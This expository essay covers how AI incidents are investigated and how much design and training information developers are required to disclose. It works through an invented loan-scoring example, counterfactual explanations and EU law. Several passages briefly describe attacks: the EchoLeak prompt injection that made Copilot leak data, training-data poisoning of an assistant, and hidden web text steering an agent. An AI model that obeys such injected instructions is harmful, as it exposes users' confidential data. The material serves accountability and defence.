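# Disclosure of design parameters and training metadata after AI incidents, and the limits of explaining automated decisions

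## What must be explained after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the operation or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a wrongly refused loan, a leaked mailbox or an injured pedestrian. The job of finding out what went wrong may fall to the company that used the system, the company that built it, a regulator, a court, or the harmed person's lawyer. These investigators tend to meet two obstacles: the system may work in a way that nobody can readily follow, and its maker may decline to show how it was built.

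*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of AI incidents now in use, which differ on whether they include near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* counts only actual harms as incidents and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". The definition in the EU's AI Act also mainly covers harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events. California's law on the most capable models falls somewhere between. Its reportable events include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has yet been harmed.

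The difference matters to investigators because they may have no report of an event that falls outside the definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. EchoLeak looks like a hazard under the OECD's definition, but it could well be an incident under the database's.

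### Three questions about one refusal

A small invented example helps here. A bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × income + years in job − 3 × debt

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 8 or more. An applicant earns €30,000, has held her job for 2 years and owes €10,000. Her score is 2 × 3 + 2 − 3 × 1 = 5, so the bank refuses her.

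The arithmetic fully explains why the system gave this output, but it may not reveal what caused the failure. Suppose the €10,000 debt belongs to another woman of the same name. The arithmetic is still correct and still accounts for the 5, but the cause was a mix-up in a credit file. Or suppose the file is accurate, but the model penalises debt heavily because a clerk mislabelled a batch of old loans. Then the failure began when the model was made, perhaps years before she applied.

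Neither finding establishes who is answerable. Lawyers and regulators distinguish the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If the bank bought its model from a software firm, the bank, the firm and the agency that kept the credit file may each have had a duty to check something. Law and contract determine which of them owes the applicant anything.

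The more complicated a system is, the harder it is to trace an output to its cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial advice firm whose assistant runs on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have planted bad examples in the model's training data, corrupted an entry in the document store from which the assistant retrieves facts, or slipped instructions into a text that the assistant read (prompt injection). A model update or a weak check on the transaction tool could also be the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that investigators should keep open throughout the possibility that the model worked as built and did harm without any attack.

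An incident often has more than one cause. In EchoLeak, as Ezell and colleagues reconstruct it from public information, an attacker wrote the malicious email, the software around the model failed to filter it, and the model either mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them and complied anyway. Public advisories do not show which of these the model did.

### How a model comes about

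The bank's developers chose what the score should predict (whether a borrower repays), which three facts to use, the formula's simple shape, and the cut-off at 8. They then ran a training procedure on the files of past borrowers to set the 2 and the −3 in the formula. Such a procedure typically starts from arbitrary numbers, compares the resulting predictions with what the borrowers did, and adjusts each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until further changes stop helping. The final numbers are the model's weights.

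So there are four different things that an investigator might ask to see.

| | In the bank's model | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Design parameters**: choices that developers make about the system | The cut-off at 8 | The standing instructions that precede every conversation |
| **Learned weights**: numbers that training sets | The −3 on debt | Any one of billions of such numbers |
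| **Training data**: the examples themselves | One borrower's file: €42,000 income, 6 years in job, €5,000 debt, repaid | A web page |
| **Training metadata**: information about the examples | A note that the files date from 2015 to 2019, and that "default" means 90 days without payment | The share of the text that came from each source |

People choose design parameters and can usually explain their choices. These are easily confused with a model's learned weights, which engineers also commonly call "parameters", as in "a model with billions of parameters".

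Large language models go through more stages than the bank's formula, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists them in order. Developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text and other material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that material. Developers then adjust the weights further in post-training, for instance by training the model on chosen examples of good answers or by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. Next, they build the model into a working system with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access. A system that can also plan and use tools to act on a user's behalf is an agent. Developers continue to make updates after release.

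A fault can enter at any of these stages, and different companies sometimes handle different ones. The fault doesn't have to be in the model's weights. According to Ezell and colleagues, a change in May 2025 to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

The bank's formula is misleadingly easy to read. Anyone can see from it that debt counts against an applicant, and by how much. Real models may have billions of weights, which combine through many layers of calculation, and a complete print-out of them would contain no formula this readable.

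### What the records contain

Developers who document their work often use one of two formats that researchers proposed in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its format from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics. A datasheet contains written answers about why someone created the dataset, who paid for it, and whether it is a sample and, if so, a representative one. It also covers how the collectors obtained the data, whether the people in it consented, who labelled and cleaned it, and whether they kept the raw version. In the bank's case, the developer ought to state in the answer about sampling that the files cover only people who got loans, and contain nothing on how refused applicants would have done. But a datasheet is its author's account, and Gebru and colleagues expressly did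 not intend it as proof of what a dataset contains.

The companion format describes the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

- model details, such as version and type
- intended use
- the factors that may change performance, such as demographic group or environment
- metrics, including decision thresholds
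- evaluation data
- training data
- results, broken down by group
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The bank's cut-off of 8 would go under metrics. The format limits what an investigator can learn, since Mitchell and colleagues accepted that the training-data section "may not be possible to provide in practice" and said that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques. According to *EvalCards* (2025), the original guidance also predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Some developers therefore publish system cards, which cover the whole product and not only the model.

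Developers largely decide how much to include in these documents. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, compared several. Meta's card for its language model LLaMA listed each source's share of the training data, including 67% from CCNet, a collection of web text, and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. The card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give further details of the architecture, hardware, dataset construction or training method. The NTIA observed that readers of such documents can hardly tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

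EU law sets a minimum list of what providers must document for systems it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. In the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, the list covers the system's general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise for. It also covers where the training data came from and how providers selected, labelled and cleaned it. This comes close to an itemised definition of design parameters and training metadata.

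All of this describes a system before an incident. To investigate the incident itself, an investigator needs logs, the records a system generates as it runs. For an agent, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the prompts, any outside material that reached the model, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, its actions and its final outputs, along with times and version numbers. They also want a change log for each new version, listing what the developers altered in the training data, the learning methods and the surrounding software, so that an investigator can check whether a recent update introduced the problem. Logs are not kept indefinitely; in 2025, Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days.

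Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even a full log can miss the decisive moment. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs focus on inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, whereas many serious failures come from a breakdown between people and machine, such as an unclear division of roles or a supervisor who did not actually supervise.

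### Two ways of being a black box

People call a system a black box when they cannot follow its inner workings, whether because of secrecy or technical inscrutability. A bank's formula is secret if the bank withholds it from an applicant it has refused, even if a schoolchild could follow the formula once it was disclosed. A large language model is technically inscrutable because, even if the company publishes every weight, nobody can trace by eye how those billions of numbers produced a given sentence. A court order can force the bank to disclose its formula, but it cannot make the language model understandable. For that, an investigator needs experts, special methods or a different model.

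Many commercial language models are black boxes in both senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models. It says that developers need to withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but that doing so makes independent study harder.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people designed it for a purpose and judged it fit for that purpose, and others can examine both the design and the judgement. An advertising company may be unable to tell why one person saw a particular advertisement, but it knows what the system is for and whether it makes money. On this view, inscrutability is a choice made by those who control the system. The argument is useful for answerability because it directs attention to what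 the bank knew and tested before it relied on the model. It is less useful to the refused applicant if she wants to know why she in particular scored 5. Kroll was also writing about systems built for a specific purpose, which a general-purpose language model does not have in the same sense.

### Who can see what

How far an investigation gets depends heavily on what the investigator can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access covers the model's internals and the records of how it was made, such as weights, training data and configuration. Grey-box access covers material from deployment, such as logs, prompts and the document store, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and whatever else can be observed from outside. "Black box" here describes the investigator's position rather than the model, so the same system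 can be a black box to a regulator while its provider has white-box access.

In their imagined case of the financial assistant, the provider has white-box access and traces the bad advice to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The advice firm, with grey-box access, can show with medium confidence that the suspect entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour alone, and that the recorded checks on transactions ran as configured. The regulator can show from outside that the harmful advice was systematic, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs were at fault, and by then the provider has updated the model. These results are stipulated, not experimental. They do illustrate an awkward pattern in which the provider usually holds the most durable and often most informative evidence, the weights and the training history, while the party that first notices the harm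 has logs at best.

Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) limits white-box access to the model's internals and defines grey-box access as a partial view of them. It puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This division is useful because it separates requests to examine the model from requests to see how it was made, which a court or regulator might well treat differently.

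People disagree about what investigators and injured people should be entitled to. Some argue that the law should compel developers to hand over their design and training records, because design and training are often where the causes of an incident lie. Others argue that the person affected needs an explanation of the decision, which a company can give without disclosing the algorithm. Critics of after-the-fact explanations consider them too unreliable for serious decisions and would replace opaque models with ones simple enough for a person to follow. Defenders of trade secrecy respond that a model's construction is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that the law should protect it even after an incident.

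## The case for compelling disclosure of design and training records

People who favour compulsory disclosure accept that nobody can tell from a large model's weights why it made a decision. But they think an investigation can still find out a lot by examining the choices people made in building the model. If one of the bank's design choices led to a wrongful refusal, the evidence is probably in design documents, emails and test results, which a court could order the bank to produce.

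In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) observed that data-protection law and machine-learning research had both focused almost entirely on inscrutability. Among other remedies, they suggested rejecting a model that relies on relationships no human can understand, unless its developers can produce documents that justify how they built it.

### Design choices in court

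Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, apply this argument to litigation. They start from abstraction, the engineering practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate, so that its users can ignore how it works inside. For example, if a coffee machine's maker specifies filtered water, bad coffee made with tap water is the user's fault, but if the maker just specifies water, it may be the maker's fault. The engineers who chose the specification were probably thinking about cost and convenience, but they were also allocating blame, and after some years people forget that anyone made that choice.

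The same thing can happen with software that detects tumours. Suppose the developers trained it on evenly lit images, a doctor gives it one taken under a bright lamp, and it misses a cancer that later kills the patient. If the developers had defined the input as "evenly lit images", the doctor would have been responsible for the lighting. They defined it as "images", so she can argue that she had no reason to think lighting mattered. Selbst and colleagues want the court to examine that definition instead of accepting it as a fact about the product. For instance, it could ask whether the hospital could have taken better images more cheaply than the developers could have made the software handle every kind of light. The doctor may still win, but the court would decide who was responsible for the lighting instead of leaving that to the developers' definition.

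Design choices also matter in discrimination cases. Under US employment law, an applicant can challenge a hiring practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. If the employer shows that the practice serves its business, the applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed. An employer that bought its hiring software off the shelf will say it could only accept or reject the product as sold. If the court agrees, the applicant has to find a better product on the market, and there may not be one. But if the court sees the product as the result of choices about data and targets, the applicant can point to a version the vendor could have built.

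In Colorado, a tool used for bail decisions predicts whether a defendant will miss a single court date or face a new charge. Judges mainly want to know who will deliberately flee, but people also miss court because they forget, and text-message reminders improve attendance. The ACLU of Colorado, a civil-liberties group, pointed out that the researchers who checked the tool were able to separate missed dates that led to a court sanction from the others. The researchers still kept the broader target in their proposed revision. To make this criticism, the ACLU needed to know what the tool was built to predict, but not how it calculated its predictions.

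Selbst and colleagues argue that courts already examine designs when the law clearly calls for it. In product liability cases, courts ask what the manufacturer could have done differently, and in some software copyright cases they retrace the programmer's steps in reverse order. These cases are fairly good evidence that judges are competent to examine automated systems, although in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court showed little interest in how a vendor had built its proprietary risk score. The court allowed a sentencing judge to consider the score, provided that it did not determine the sentence. Even competent judges may have nothing to examine, and Selbst and colleagues accept that much of the necessary information may be hard to find. They therefore also want developers to document their design choices in detail, with reasons.

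### What an investigator of an agent would receive

Ezell and colleagues have worked out which records developers of AI agents should keep. They start with what can go wrong, using a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back to the airline's management.

They sort the causes into three groups, which include system factors and contextual factors. System factors come from how the developer built the agent: the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user. Contextual factors arise in a particular use, such as a vague request, a malicious web page or a tool that fails. For example, a customer-service agent that normally looks up people's orders may give only generic advice because the order database limits how often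 it can connect.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent carried out the task. An agent adding card payments to a website might overlook code that already exists (observation), misread what a subscription involves (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one was available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe visible faults in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

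An incident can have causes in all three groups, each suggesting a different repair. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send out private data, the developer can improve the agent's input filter, and the company using the agent can block the page.

The causes of incidents determine which records are needed. Ezell and colleagues divide these records into those that should go in an incident report and those that developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for them.

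| | In the incident report | Kept, and handed over on request |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| **System** | Links to public documentation, the exact version, and settings that are not sensitive | Architecture, training methods and data, test results, safeguards, and a change log for each version |
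| **Tools** | Each tool's version, what it lets the agent do, what it needs for access, and what it collects about the user | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

A language model's output is partly random, so an investigator who wants to replay an incident needs the same version of the model with the same settings. Training records can help the investigator decide where to look. If the developer used human ratings to train the model, for example, the investigator might check whether the raters were biased or whether someone had tampered with the ratings.

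A replay may also require the scaffolding code or the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues would reserve such access for incidents serious enough to justify it. They want developers to prepare secure ways to provide it, such as work on the developer's premises or a special interface with technical support. They also suggest joint testing, citing the pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model by the UK and US AI safety institutes.

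In the EchoLeak case, these records might answer questions that the public advisories leave open. The logs would contain the email as the model received it. The model's written reasoning might show whether it processed the hidden commands as a user's request, although such reasoning does not always match what produced the output. Documentation of Microsoft's patch would let outsiders judge whether the patch was adequate.

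Whoever receives the disclosed records must be able to use them. Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators may lack the technical expertise to do so, and that the public will learn nothing if investigations stay confidential. They suggest publishing some of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends.

### Error rates as a trigger for disclosure

This kind of investigation begins only after somebody notices an incident. A refused applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot tell whether the bank's model fails people like her every day. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a test that would reveal such failures.

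Cofone and Strandburg first ask whose interests secrecy serves. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has its own interests and knows things about its conduct that the other cannot observe. (The "agent" here is a person or organisation, not an AI system.) Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisation making the decision as its agent. This is a natural way to see a government office, and they extend it to lenders, employers and landlords, arguing that the law already gives these businesses duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate.

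Such an organisation can put its own interests first at two points. When it designs or buys a system, it may spend too little on accuracy, or correct only the mistakes that hurt it. A bank notices every loan that goes bad, but it rarely learns what happened to the good customers it turned away. Later, if somebody asks to see the design, the bank has a reason to refuse because the records would expose poor work. It is unlikely to admit this, and will say instead that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these fears are sometimes justified, but they object to relying on the bank's word alone.

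Applicants can game a score only if they can easily change something that raises it without making them better borrowers. They cannot control what the bank chose to predict, which files it trained on or what type of model it used, so the bank can disclose all of these without helping anyone to cheat. Whether disclosure would help competitors is a harder question and belongs to the debate over trade secrets.

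The test would first require every organisation that makes important decisions by algorithm to publish how those decisions are distributed across social groups. Each organisation would also have to publish an "error profile", a table of how often the system wrongly refuses and wrongly accepts people in each group. Cofone and Strandburg see no legitimate objection to publishing this table, since it does not reveal how to raise one's score or how to build the model.

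The following figures are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank, some born in the country and some recently arrived, and an auditor can somehow tell who would have repaid.

| Invented figures | Born in the country | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would have repaid | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrongly refused | 300 (5% of those who would have repaid) | 225 (15%) |
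| Would have defaulted | 2,000 | 500 |
| Wrongly accepted | 700 (35% of those who would have defaulted) | 25 (5%) |
| All errors | 1,000 (12.5% of applicants) | 250 (12.5%) |

The bank refuses creditworthy newcomers three times as often as creditworthy natives, and it is far more likely to approve natives who will default than newcomers who will. If it published only its accuracy, 87.5%, it would seem to treat both groups equally well. Cofone and Strandburg call this imbalance in errors disparate asymmetry and consider it a strong sign of trouble. They find it in COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders and more often wrongly cleared white ones.

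A suspicious pattern would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the bank would have to disclose more unless it could give a good reason for the pattern. There is sometimes a good reason to make one kind of error more often than another. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and it is probably worse to deny food aid to a hungry family than to give it to one that could manage without. The bank might say that it has to be careful about defaults, but that would hardly explain why it is so much more careful with newcomers than with everyone else.

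If the explanation fails, the bank must reveal more, in stages if necessary. Cofone and Strandburg describe several levels of detail:

- a general description of the method
- the sources of the training data and how well they represent the population
- code with the sensitive parts removed
- the model's intended uses and the plan for monitoring it

A general description reveals the least and is often the least useful form of disclosure. For instance, an employer may say that its hiring model follows a principle of fairness without telling applicants who was in the training data. Cofone and Strandburg prefer public disclosure, but where that would do real damage, they would send the details to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court that can keep them confidential.

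Suppose the bank's records show that only 300 of its 20,000 training files came from newcomers, and that "years in job" counts only work done in the country. A newcomer earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has worked for five years, one of them here. Her score is 2 × 4 + 1 − 3 × 1 = 6, and the bank refuses her. If it counted all five years, she would score 10 and get the loan. The error table gave a reason to check the design records, which revealed a rule that somebody can defend or change. Real records may not identify a cause so clearly.

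The example's weakest part is the all-knowing auditor, because the bank has no record of whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating error rates from test data, from the outcomes of past decisions, or from a more thorough review of a sample of cases. Only the review covers the refused applicants, and it replaces the model's prediction with a more careful one.

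When nobody can estimate the errors, Cofone and Strandburg use the outcomes instead. In the example, the bank lends to 80% of natives and 65% of newcomers, which it can calculate without knowing who would have repaid. A gap of that size could also support the presumption, but it is weaker evidence because the groups might differ in how often they repay.

Such differences also make the error table harder to interpret. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score whose positive predictions are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. An honest bank with a carefully built model may therefore produce a table that looks suspicious. This is a good reason to use the table as Cofone and Strandburg do, to prompt questions rather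 than to prove discrimination.

The test suits systems that make the same yes-or-no decision thousands of times. For language models and agents, Cofone and Strandburg propose comparable measures, such as whether outputs consistently lean in one direction or differ in accuracy between groups. These might reveal that an assistant gives some customers worse advice, but they would not have revealed a single flaw such as EchoLeak. An investigator would need the logs and change records that Ezell and colleagues describe to find a flaw of that kind.

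### Earlier proposals

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, a 2017 paper by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could work out how an accident happened. It would not record why the developers had built the machine that way.

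How much detail such a recorder needs depends on who will use it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know, in time, that the car has not recognised the cyclist, while an engineer investigating the crash needs a full account of how the car's systems reached their decisions.

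In the United States, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, require large companies to assess their high-risk decision systems and describe each system's design, training data and purpose. Companies could have kept these assessments private. A revised bill in 2022 would have required them to send summaries to the Commission, which would have published some of the information. The sponsors introduced another version in 2023, but Congress passed none of the three.

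### Cost, small developers and thinner records

Keeping records costs money, and most of them will never help an investigation. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefit to society exceeds their cost, including the cost of creating and storing logs. They still think that handing over source code and training data would be warranted, and probably required, in an accident investigation or a high-stakes lawsuit. Developers cannot know in advance which records an accident will make important, so they have to keep many that they will never need.

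Ezell and colleagues would limit the burden by varying how long developers keep logs. Developers would keep all logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation opened or if the agent helps with financial decisions, has access to shopping accounts or processes weapons-related material. Investigators could still lose the evidence they need if the default period is short. The financial assistant that Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagined went wrong over several weeks, so under a 30-day limit the earliest evidence might disappear before the first client complained.

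Keeping logs for longer reduces users' privacy, because the logs contain their private conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agreements to approved customers under which the companies store none of the customers' data by default. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that these agreements may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that developers be strict about who qualifies.

Calculating error rates also takes work, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that developers are well placed to do it, since they already select the training data and measure how their models perform. They would accept estimates, as long as the developer used good methods and disclosed them.

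Paperwork burdens small firms more than large ones. Legislators can exempt small firms, as the 2019 bill largely did by covering only companies with average yearly receipts above $50 million, companies holding data on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers. But an exemption disadvantages people harmed by a small firm's product, and there can be many of them, since a tiny developer's model can screen applicants for a very large employer. The EU's AI Act instead lets small firms provide their technical documentation in a simplified form. Cofone and Strandburg would have the developer calculate the error profile and require the organisation using the system to obtain and publish it. A small lender would then not have to analyse a model it bought, but a small developer's burden would not be reduced.

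Disclosure duties could also lead companies to write less down. A cautious company might stop writing memos about its model's poor performance on newcomers if a jury could later read them, and perhaps stop running the tests that lead to them. Ezell and colleagues report that uncertainty about liability can already discourage organisations from documenting incidents fully.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that the gap should count against the company. A bank that cannot produce an error profile for an important system has failed the minimum standard, and policymakers might forbid it to keep using the system. Selbst and colleagues expect courts to apply similar pressure, because developers who know that judges will ask about design have a reason to save on litigation by designing more transparently.

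Penalising missing records works well when the records have a fixed form, since anyone can see that an error table is missing. It works less well for the reasons behind a design, because an outsider can hardly tell if the developers discussed a safer option and never wrote it down, or if a lawyer wrote the official rationale a year later. A law with such penalties would therefore have to specify the required records in some detail, and probably also when developers must write them.

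## The case for explaining the decision and keeping the algorithm closed

The woman who was refused a loan may have no use for the bank's design documents. She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether it made a mistake, and what would get her a loan next time. Some lawyers and computer scientists argue that the bank can tell her this in a few sentences without showing anyone its formula or training records.

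Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it if it is wrong, and see what to change to get a better result, and that she doesn't need to know how the model works to do any of this. They point out that people can hold about seven items in working memory, while neural networks at the time already had more than ten million weights. A law requiring companies to convey a model's internal logic to lay people could in effect forbid many standard models.

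Wachter and colleagues instead propose counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 and would have approved it if she earned £45,000. They want companies to give such explanations for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a person took part in the decision.

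### How to find a counterfactual

When developers train a model, they keep the files of past borrowers fixed and adjust the weights until the predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's file until the model gives the desired score, while changing the file as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues express this as a search for the altered file x′ that solves

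min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In the bank's case, the terms mean the following:

- x is the applicant's real file: €30,000 income, 2 years in the job, €10,000 debt.
- x′ is the altered file that the bank is looking for.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file.
- y′ is the score she needs, which is 8.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the squared gap between those two scores. For her real file it is (5 − 8)² = 9, and for any file that scores exactly 8 it is 0.
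- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real file and the altered one.
- λ is a number that sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance.

If λ is small, the best solution leaves the file almost unchanged and misses the target. The bank therefore solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the altered file scores close enough to 8. With a complicated model, the search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points, keep the best result, and suggest using the others as additional explanations.

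The distance needs some thought, because euros and years are not directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest this as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all inputs, of (size of the change ÷ MAD of that input)

Median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much an input usually varies. To calculate it for income, the bank finds the median income in its files, works out how far each borrower's income is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. A €10,000 change then counts for little if borrowers' incomes vary widely.

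This distance also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs. Suppose the bank instead squared each change before adding them up, with money measured in tens of thousands of euros. In the closest successful file, the applicant would then earn about €4,300 more, owe about €6,400 less and stay in her job for another two and a half months. That answer is correct but awkward to give a customer.

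Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a small neural network with 941 weights, which they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each of five students, they asked what changes to the student's data would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, some answers included impossible earlier grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD distance, the answers were easy to read. One student needed an exam score of 34. Another needed to score 33.5 and be white, which revealed that the network was using race.

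### Three true answers to one refusal

In the bank's model, any one of these changes would have reversed the refusal:

- an income of €45,000: 2 × 4.5 + 2 − 3 × 1 = 8
- five years in the job: 2 × 3 + 5 − 3 × 1 = 8
- no debt: 2 × 3 + 2 − 3 × 0 = 8

All three are true, so the bank could honestly give any of them as its explanation. It might say that it reports the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how it measures distance. The MADs in the last row are invented.

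| How the bank measures distance | €15,000 more income | 3 more years in job | €10,000 less debt | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, money in tens of thousands | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | No debt |
| Unweighted, money in thousands | 15 | 3 | 10 | Five years in job |
| Divided by MADs of €15,000, 2 years and €5,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | €45,000 income |

The bank's choice of explanation can matter a great deal to the applicant. Suppose again that the €10,000 debt belongs to another woman with the same name. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had no debt, she will reply that she has none, and the bank can correct the file. If it tells her that she needed to earn €45,000, she may look for a better-paid job. A bank that wants few complaints has some reason to prefer the answer about income.

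Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may be too narrow, and recommend giving people several different ones. They let the choice depend on the circumstances of each case, such as which facts the person can change. This still gives whoever writes the explanation a lot of discretion. A regulator could reduce it by requiring the bank to report every input that would have reversed the decision on its own. This would be easy with three inputs, but with several hundred the list might be too long to be useful.

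A counterfactual also does not guarantee that the applicant will be approved if she meets its condition. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat the inputs as independent rather than model how one affects another. If the applicant waits three years to reach five years in the job, her income and debts will probably change too, and the bank may be using a different model by then.

### What the company keeps to itself

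The search requires access to the model, but the bank can run it and give the applicant only the result, without showing her the weights, the code or other people's files. Companies usually object that transparency would reveal trade secrets, violate other people's privacy and help applicants game the system, and Wachter and colleagues offer this approach as a way around those objections.

Explaining a decision can reveal much of a very simple model. The three answers above show that €15,000 of extra income, three more years in the job and €10,000 less debt all have the same effect on the score. Anyone who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to −3, and can then use the applicant's file to find the cut-off. A single explanation of a model with hundreds of inputs would reveal far less, although a determined competitor could collect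 many explanations.

The bank also cannot explain how to qualify without helping people cheat. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her debt could pay it off, or she could borrow from her brother for a week to clear it just before she reapplies.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that a computer makes entirely on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can obtain a copy of her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such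 a decision.

Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR did not give people a binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has since disagreed.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the CJEU in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the Court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Article 22 could still apply to the agency even though it did not itself refuse the contract. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score counts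 as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation.

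When CK challenged this, a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to provide. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good, although the phone company had refused her because of her credit.

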